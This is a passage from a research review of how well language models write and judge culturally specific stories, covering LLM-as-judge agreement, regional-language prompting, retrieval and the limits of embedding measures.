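Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two people each approve 80 percent of the answers, they will agree 68 percent of the time by chance, so agreement of 84 percent gives a kappa of only 0.5. Individual models agreed with the human judges at 0.79 to 0.81, about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But the models shared around two-thirds of their errors, so a vote among several of them would leave many mistakes uncorrected.

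Finding errors in a long text is much harder. *JuICE* (2026) tests this on 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two language models flagged possible errors, and the researchers kept only the 7,470 that every human checker accepted. In one story set in Bangladesh, the character goes to a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

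The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, and GPT-5.5 had 0.50. The table gives the share of errors found by the six best judges, from the lowest to the highest.

| Kind of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36–72% |
| Cultural inaccuracy | 38–69% |
| Wrong boundaries for a cultural concept | 28–47% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

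Missing context is the closest of these error types to missing detail, and even the best judge caught less than a third of it. Some judges' scores may be too high, because earlier versions of Gemini and GPT helped propose the errors. No model caught more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found. A second native speaker would miss some errors too, so a perfect score isn't a fair benchmark.

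Giving the judge definitions and examples of each kind of error helped a little. Gemma 4 31B went from finding 34 percent of the errors to 39 percent, but it also raised more false alarms. Checking the text's claims against Wikipedia gave an F1 of only 0.20, and using Google Search gave 0.12. These scores are low partly because many of the errors, such as a character visiting a coffee shop, aren't false claims that a source could contradict.

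A cautious judge can still help pick out passages to check. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to say whether individual sentences contained an error, 77 percent of the sentences it flagged did, but it flagged only 24 percent of the sentences with errors. A person could reasonably start with the flagged sentences, but shouldn't assume that the rest are fine. Newer models may do better.

Ochieng and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, score on the same 0-to-100 scale as their human readers. The table shows how closely the models' scores followed the readers' average. The middle column is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the readers give identical scores.

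| Community | Agreement among readers | Correlation between models and readers |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The models followed the Luo scores closely and the AmaXhosa scores poorly, even though readers in each community agreed among themselves about equally well. Disagreement among readers therefore doesn't explain the differences. With only about 40 stories per community, though, a correlation of 0.40 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

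The Xichangana results from Mozambique are more worrying. The readers gave these stories an average of 24.5, while the models scored them 35 to 45 points higher. One reader found no cultural markers in them. The models perhaps gave credit for fluent stories with no obvious errors, and stories about an unnamed tribe tend to fit that description. These were also the only stories in Portuguese, so the language may have contributed to the gap.

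*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also found generous scoring by a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and one human annotator scored 1,238 answers on four criteria. On two of them, the human's average was 0.05 and the model's was above 0.5, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.1. On another, the model ranked the answers almost exactly as the human did but gave scores twice as high. A judge that ranks accurately but scores too high could be used to find which of two models writes better stories, but not whether either writes good ones.

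How closely a model's scores match people's can also depend on the language of the story. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Arabic correlated with people's scores at 0.7 to 0.9. For stories in English about the same cultures, the correlations were moderate at best, and one was −0.6. The human raters also agreed less with each other on the English stories, so their scores were a less reliable standard for judging the model's.

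This suggests giving language models narrow tasks, such as listing every name a story gives its characters, which is much easier than noticing that a funeral lacks a *guar*. If a tester wants a model to score whole stories, people from each community should score some of them first, so that the tester can check whether the model's scores are reliable for that community.

### Why readers' preferences are a poor test

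Companies often compare models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) give a reason not to test for generic writing this way. They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For each language, speakers living in the matching country wrote a moral, or short statement of the lesson, for each story. GPT-4o and other models also wrote morals and were told to answer as a native speaker from that country.

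The researchers then showed readers pairs of morals and collected more than 2,100 choices. Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones in every condition, but GPT-4o's morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice".

Survey readers who compare two morals can't see this repetition. A polished, general statement about justice looks good to someone who doesn't know that readers in other countries are getting nearly the same one. A smooth story about a "tribal ritual" could win such comparisons for the same reason, especially with readers who have never been to Odisha.

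When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own country. This preference was much weaker than their preference for GPT-4o's morals.

The study is a warning rather than direct evidence, because a one-sentence moral has no room for names or customs. The variety that GPT-4o lacked was also mostly between individuals rather than cultures. On a scale where 1 means identical, two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if they wrote in different languages and 0.43 if they shared one. But Bhagat and colleagues' test of Indian stories supports the same warning, since local annotators' ratings were only weakly related to the number of errors.

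The table compares these methods with two from earlier sections, masking and counting culturally specific items.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for broad terms and known names | Groups that never appear, and how often "tribal" does | Invented names, and whether a term describes a character |
| Verified naming rate | Generic labels and names that no source lists | Label substitution, and one famous tribe standing in for all the others |
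| Checking customs against ethnographic sources | Real names with generic or borrowed customs | Errors about communities that few people have studied |
| Log-odds comparison | Words that are much more common in one set of stories | Rare details, and labels that both sets share |
| Masking names and other markers | The same wording under different names | The same plot in different words |
| Counting culturally specific items | Stories with little cultural detail | Whether the detail is precise or correct |
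| Community annotators | Wrong, misplaced or forced details | Missing details, unless they also score the whole story |
| Language models as judges | Many language mistakes and factual errors, at low cost | Most missing context, and some communities' objections |
| Readers' general preference | Clumsy writing | Generic labels and repetition across stories |

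## Whether better prompts restore the detail

Someone who gets a story about an unnamed tribe can try again with a prompt that names the Sora, describes the stone-planting, is written in Odia, or includes a few pages of Vitebsky. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but mostly with whole countries or well-known traditions.

### Naming the tradition and adding detail

In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore compared writing by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with older texts from three Indian traditions. The Pabuji epic of Rajasthan is about a hero who protects cattle, and priests sing it in front of a painted scroll. Sangam poetry is Tamil verse about love and war, roughly 2,000 years old. The Bengali folk tales come from a collection that Lal Behari Day published in English in 1883. Rathore used 42 passages, with 11 from the epic, 21 from Sangam poetry and 10 from the folk tales.

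Each tradition had three prompts. The first only named the tradition, for example by asking for a story from the Pabuji epic. The second added details, such as a Rajput hero's vow to protect cattle in the Marwar desert. The third repeated the first request in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Both models answered every prompt three times, each time in a new conversation, which produced 54 texts of about 150 to 200 words.

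Rathore turned every text into an embedding, a list of numbers like the ones Lee and colleagues used to compare texts. Rathore then averaged the embeddings of each tradition's passages. A story's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that average, so a higher score means a closer match. Each figure in the table is the average score of six stories.

| Tradition | Named only | Detail added | Regional language |
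|---|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic | 0.752 | 0.708 | 0.468 |
| Sangam poetry | 0.650 | 0.582 | 0.504 |
| Bengali folk tales | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.393 |

Over all three prompts, both models' stories were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, by 0.10 to 0.19. Names alone may account for some of this difference, since a story that mentions Pabuji and Marwar will resemble passages that mention them, whatever happens in it, as Rathore acknowledges. Masking the names, as Bhatt and colleagues did with their national stories, would show how much of the resemblance remains.

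Adding detail raised only the Bengali score, by 0.03, and lowered the other two by 0.04 and 0.07. The score measures closeness to the average passage, and a faithful retelling of one episode can be further from that average than a vague summary of the whole epic, so the lower scores don't mean that detail makes stories less authentic. With six stories per figure and no significance tests, differences this small could also be due to chance.

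Models respond to extra cues, at least in other tasks. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested models on conversations that were identical except for added cues to one of ten cultures, such as the shopping site Fnac for France or Flipkart for India. One test checked whether the model took 6 p.m. to be afternoon or evening. The answers differed more between cultures when there were more cues. Such questions have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that the models became more accurate.

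### Similar to what?

Rathore also averaged each model's nine stories for a tradition and compared these averages across traditions. The similarities ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore considers this high for traditions with so little in common and concludes that the models partly homogenise them.

But the paper doesn't report how similar the authentic Bengali and Pabuji passages are to each other. If their similarity were also 0.65, the models would have kept the two traditions as distinct as they really are. The only evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which the three sets of passages form separate clusters. Such plots distort distances, so the similarity can't be measured from it.

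Averaging also inflates the similarities, because differences between individual stories cancel out. Suppose two stories from the same tradition have an average similarity of 0.6, and two from different traditions 0.4. The average of nine stories from one tradition then has a squared length of 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.6, or 0.644, and the similarity between the averages for two traditions is 0.4 ÷ 0.644, or 0.62. A figure near the top of Rathore's range could therefore come from stories that aren't especially alike.

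In a study that Rathore cites, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had Indians and Americans write with and without AI suggestions. The similarity between the two groups' writing was 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them. A score of 0.54 would mean little without a baseline, but the rise from 0.48 is evidence that the suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike.

### Writing in the regional language

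The regional-language prompts had by far the largest effect. They lowered the score by 0.11 for the Tamil tradition, 0.26 for the Rajasthani one and 0.27 for the Bengali one, compared with the two English prompts together. Taken at face value, this means that asking for a Bengali folk tale in Bengali produces a story with less Bengali character than asking for it in English.

However, the drop may come from the measure. The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, is mainly an English model, and all the authentic passages are in English translation. Rathore doesn't mention translating the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali stories into English, and lists the mismatch as one of the study's most important weaknesses. A simple check would be to translate the English-language stories into Bengali and score them again. The content would be the same, so any drop would be due to the measure, and a drop of about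 0.27 would be enough to explain the original one.

This problem also affects the comparison between traditions, because a third of the stories in each average came from regional-language prompts. An English embedding model may give Hindi, Tamil and Bengali texts similar embeddings because it represents all three poorly, which would make the traditions look more alike.

There could still be a real drop. Rathore suggests that the models have seen little text about these traditions in the regional languages, and that a Hindi prompt may bring out a formal, devotional style unlike that of a sung epic. (Pabuji's priests sing in a form of Rajasthani, not in standard Hindi.)

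Human ratings avoid the problem with embeddings. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, readers from China, Indonesia and Egypt rated the cultural relevance of stories about their countries from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.9 for stories about Indonesia in English but only 4.7 in Indonesian. Gemma 2 9B averaged 6.5 for stories about Egypt in English and 4.7 in Arabic. But Qwen2.5 7B, from a Chinese company, averaged 7.7 for stories about China in Chinese and 7.0 in English. So switching from English to the local language can make stories worse, probably when the model writes that language poorly. These are small models, and Claude Sonnet and Gemini may have less trouble.

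*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting models in several languages made their answers more varied. The researchers asked the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, each time describing the model as an assistant who spoke that language, then translated the answers into English and combined them. In one task, models named ten people in a given profession, such as writers, and the researchers scored the variety of nationalities, ethnicities and regions from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.315 when they asked three times in English, 0.370 when they also told it to be as diverse as possible, and 0.415 with the three languages.

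Prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali could produce a varied set of stories without any of them being true to its tradition, because the variety could come from differences between the languages. Similarly, if the Chinese prompt produced only Chinese writers, the Japanese prompt only Japanese writers and the English prompt only American writers, the combined list would be varied even though each prompt's list contained only one nationality.

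Rathore uses this difference to explain why the two studies disagree, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also checked accuracy. They had people search for Chinese names that the models had given. The searchers confirmed that 92 of 105 names from prompts in Chinese belonged to someone in the right profession, compared with 77 of 105 from prompts in English that only called the assistant Chinese-speaking.

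Two other differences probably matter more. Wang and colleagues translated the answers before measuring variety, which avoided Rathore's problem with English embeddings. There is also a lot of Chinese text about Chinese singers and writers, while there may be little Hindi text about Pabuji and surely even less Odia text about Sora funerals. A user in Odisha therefore shouldn't expect the gains Wang and colleagues found for Chinese.

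### Notes, facts and web searches

A prompt can also include background material. In the simplest version, the model writes this material itself. *Kahani* is a tool for illustrated children's stories that uses GPT-4 Turbo, the model that wrote the "tribal" funerals. The tool first has the model list what the request implies about things like place and religion, then adds this list to the story prompt. In one story about a train journey from Kerala, the heroine packs jackfruit chips, whereas ChatGPT's version has "lush greenery" outside the window.

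In *Kahani*, Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues (2024) had 18 parents and teachers from different parts of India each compare two pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the Kahani tool and the other from ChatGPT-4. Kahani tied with or beat ChatGPT-4 in 27 of the 36 comparisons, but three of the five ratings behind that figure concern the pictures. On the text alone, participants rated Kahani higher for cultural nuance (p = 0.04) and culture-specific words (p = 0.03), but their ratings for plot did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). The two significant text results are fairly weak because the researchers ran seven such tests, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for that.

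The researchers also told ChatGPT to write at a fifth-grade reading level, which may have kept out local words. They describe only a word limit for Kahani. Participants found ChatGPT's stories easier to read.

Kahani's notes can be general. For a story set in Dalhousie, a hill station in the Himalayas, they described the heroine's name as a common Indian one and a ruined building as something that might evoke superstitions "common in Indian culture". Similar notes for a funeral in Odisha might mention "tribal customs" without making the story any more specific.

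More detailed notes seem to help more. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, GPT-4o wrote out customs as chains of steps, each leading to the next. Three small models each received one relevant chain before writing a story in English. Across the three countries, the average rating for cultural relevance rose from 6.7 to 7.9. Giving the models five separate facts from an existing database instead raised it only to 7.0.

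Chains suit rituals. In a *go'ter*, for example, the hosts must transfer the spirits into the buffaloes before the partners can lead the animals away. But the chains may also have helped because they contained more information. The Egyptian chains averaged 17 steps, compared with about 10 for China and Indonesia, and the Egyptian stories improved the most. Native speakers judged 11 to 19 percent of the English-language steps in GPT-4o's chains for the non-English countries to be incorrect.

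The most careful test of giving a model outside sources found no overall benefit for stories. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for stories set in ten countries. The model wrote some without help, some with entries from a cultural database and some with Google Search. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the three methods (p = 0.83).

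Search raised Gemini's score on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia from 60 to 74 percent. Some stories also became more specific. In a story about a meal in Mexico, the versions written with sources named many dishes and games, while the version without them was much more generic. But search sometimes led Gemini to summarise its material instead of telling a story, and the raters marked those answers down. The null result therefore doesn't show that sources fail to add detail.

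Sources can also add stereotypes. When Gemini used search, it more often guessed a person's nationality from a stereotype when it should have said it was unsure. One of the database's four sources was SeeGULL, the collection of stereotypes, and about a quarter of the entries in another, CultureBank, were about the United States.

CultureBank draws on posts from sites like TikTok and Reddit, and none of these experiments came closer to using material written by the people concerned. None used texts that a community had written or approved for the purpose. A developer who wanted such texts from the Sora would have to ask for them, as the protocols Gul describes usually require.

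Even a good source can mislead a model. *The Culture Within* (2026) warns that users' claims and retrieved documents may be outdated or wrong, and that models often follow this material over their own knowledge. A model given *Dialogues with the dead* would probably write a convincing Sora funeral from the 1970s, even if the story were set in 2026.

Some systems tie the text more closely to its sources. *Competency Questions as Executable Plans* (2026) describes a way of writing heritage stories in which the model puts database entries into words one by one. The aim is for every claim to have a source, but in one set of short texts the score for source support was only 72 percent. A method that used a graph of connected facts more loosely scored 22 percent.

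### Asking which people the user means

A model could also ask which community the user has in mind, as Bhagat and colleagues suggest, but models rarely ask such questions on their own. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised about 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When just asked to respond, they nearly always answered directly. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

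In the study, models were much less likely than people to notice ambiguity of scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. "A tribal family in Odisha" is ambiguous in the same way, so models may miss that too. Background passages made the models even less likely to ask for clarification, and adding sources to a story prompt may have the same effect.

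Asking "Which tribe?" won't help a user who has never heard of the Sora or the Gadaba. The model would do better to describe some choices, such as a funeral where the dead argue with their relatives or one where two villages quarrel over buffaloes. But if it always offered those two, the other 60 tribes would still be missing. It could also write the story first, then name the tribe it chose and offer to change it, which would suit users who don't want to answer questions first. No one appears to have tested either approach on requests for fiction.

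### When the prompt demands a name

A prompt can require each story to name a real community. In the earlier example of 100 stories, 70 used only the label "tribal", 20 named a listed community and 10 gave a name that the tester couldn't find. If the new prompt made every story name a community and a third of the names were still untraceable, there would be 67 listed names and 33 untraceable ones, more than triple the earlier number of each. The untraceable share could easily be higher than a third, because without the requirement the model may have named mainly the communities it had learned best.

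Naming a specific people in the prompt doesn't guarantee correct customs either. Ochieng and colleagues named one of five African peoples in every prompt and told the models to make the stories culturally grounded. They also supplied a profile with up to 28 details about the main character and, in one version, web search results. They report the readers' scores by community but not by version, so it isn't clear whether the search helped.

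One of these stories described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as food. "This is very AI," a Xhosa reader commented. Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa readers found *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own people. An outsider would probably take either word as a sign of local knowledge, but could at least see that "a traditional dish" is vague.

A developer could avoid invented community names by having ordinary software pick a name at random from Odisha's official list of 62 tribes and put it in the prompt. This would also stop the model from choosing the Sora every time. The prompt could then include a reliable description of that tribe's customs and tell the model to leave out any ritual name it isn't sure of. The hard part would be finding good descriptions of all 62.

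### Tests on models from 2026

None of the story experiments described here used a model that clearly dates from 2026. Rathore doesn't say which versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote the stories. Ochieng and colleagues published in August 2026, but they generated their stories with older models such as GPT-4.1 and used newer ones only as judges. Current models may be better at following long prompts and using sources, but there is no evidence yet on whether they name small communities more often or describe them more accurately.

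The closest test of newer models is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It studies individualist and collectivist values rather than fiction, but its design would work for stories. The researchers wrote each prompt in English and in a local language, with and without the name of the country. Comparing the two versions that name the country isolates the effect of the language. For Odisha, the four prompts could ask for a funeral story in English or Odia, with or without the word "Sora". Sora readers who know both languages could judge the stories without translations or embeddings.
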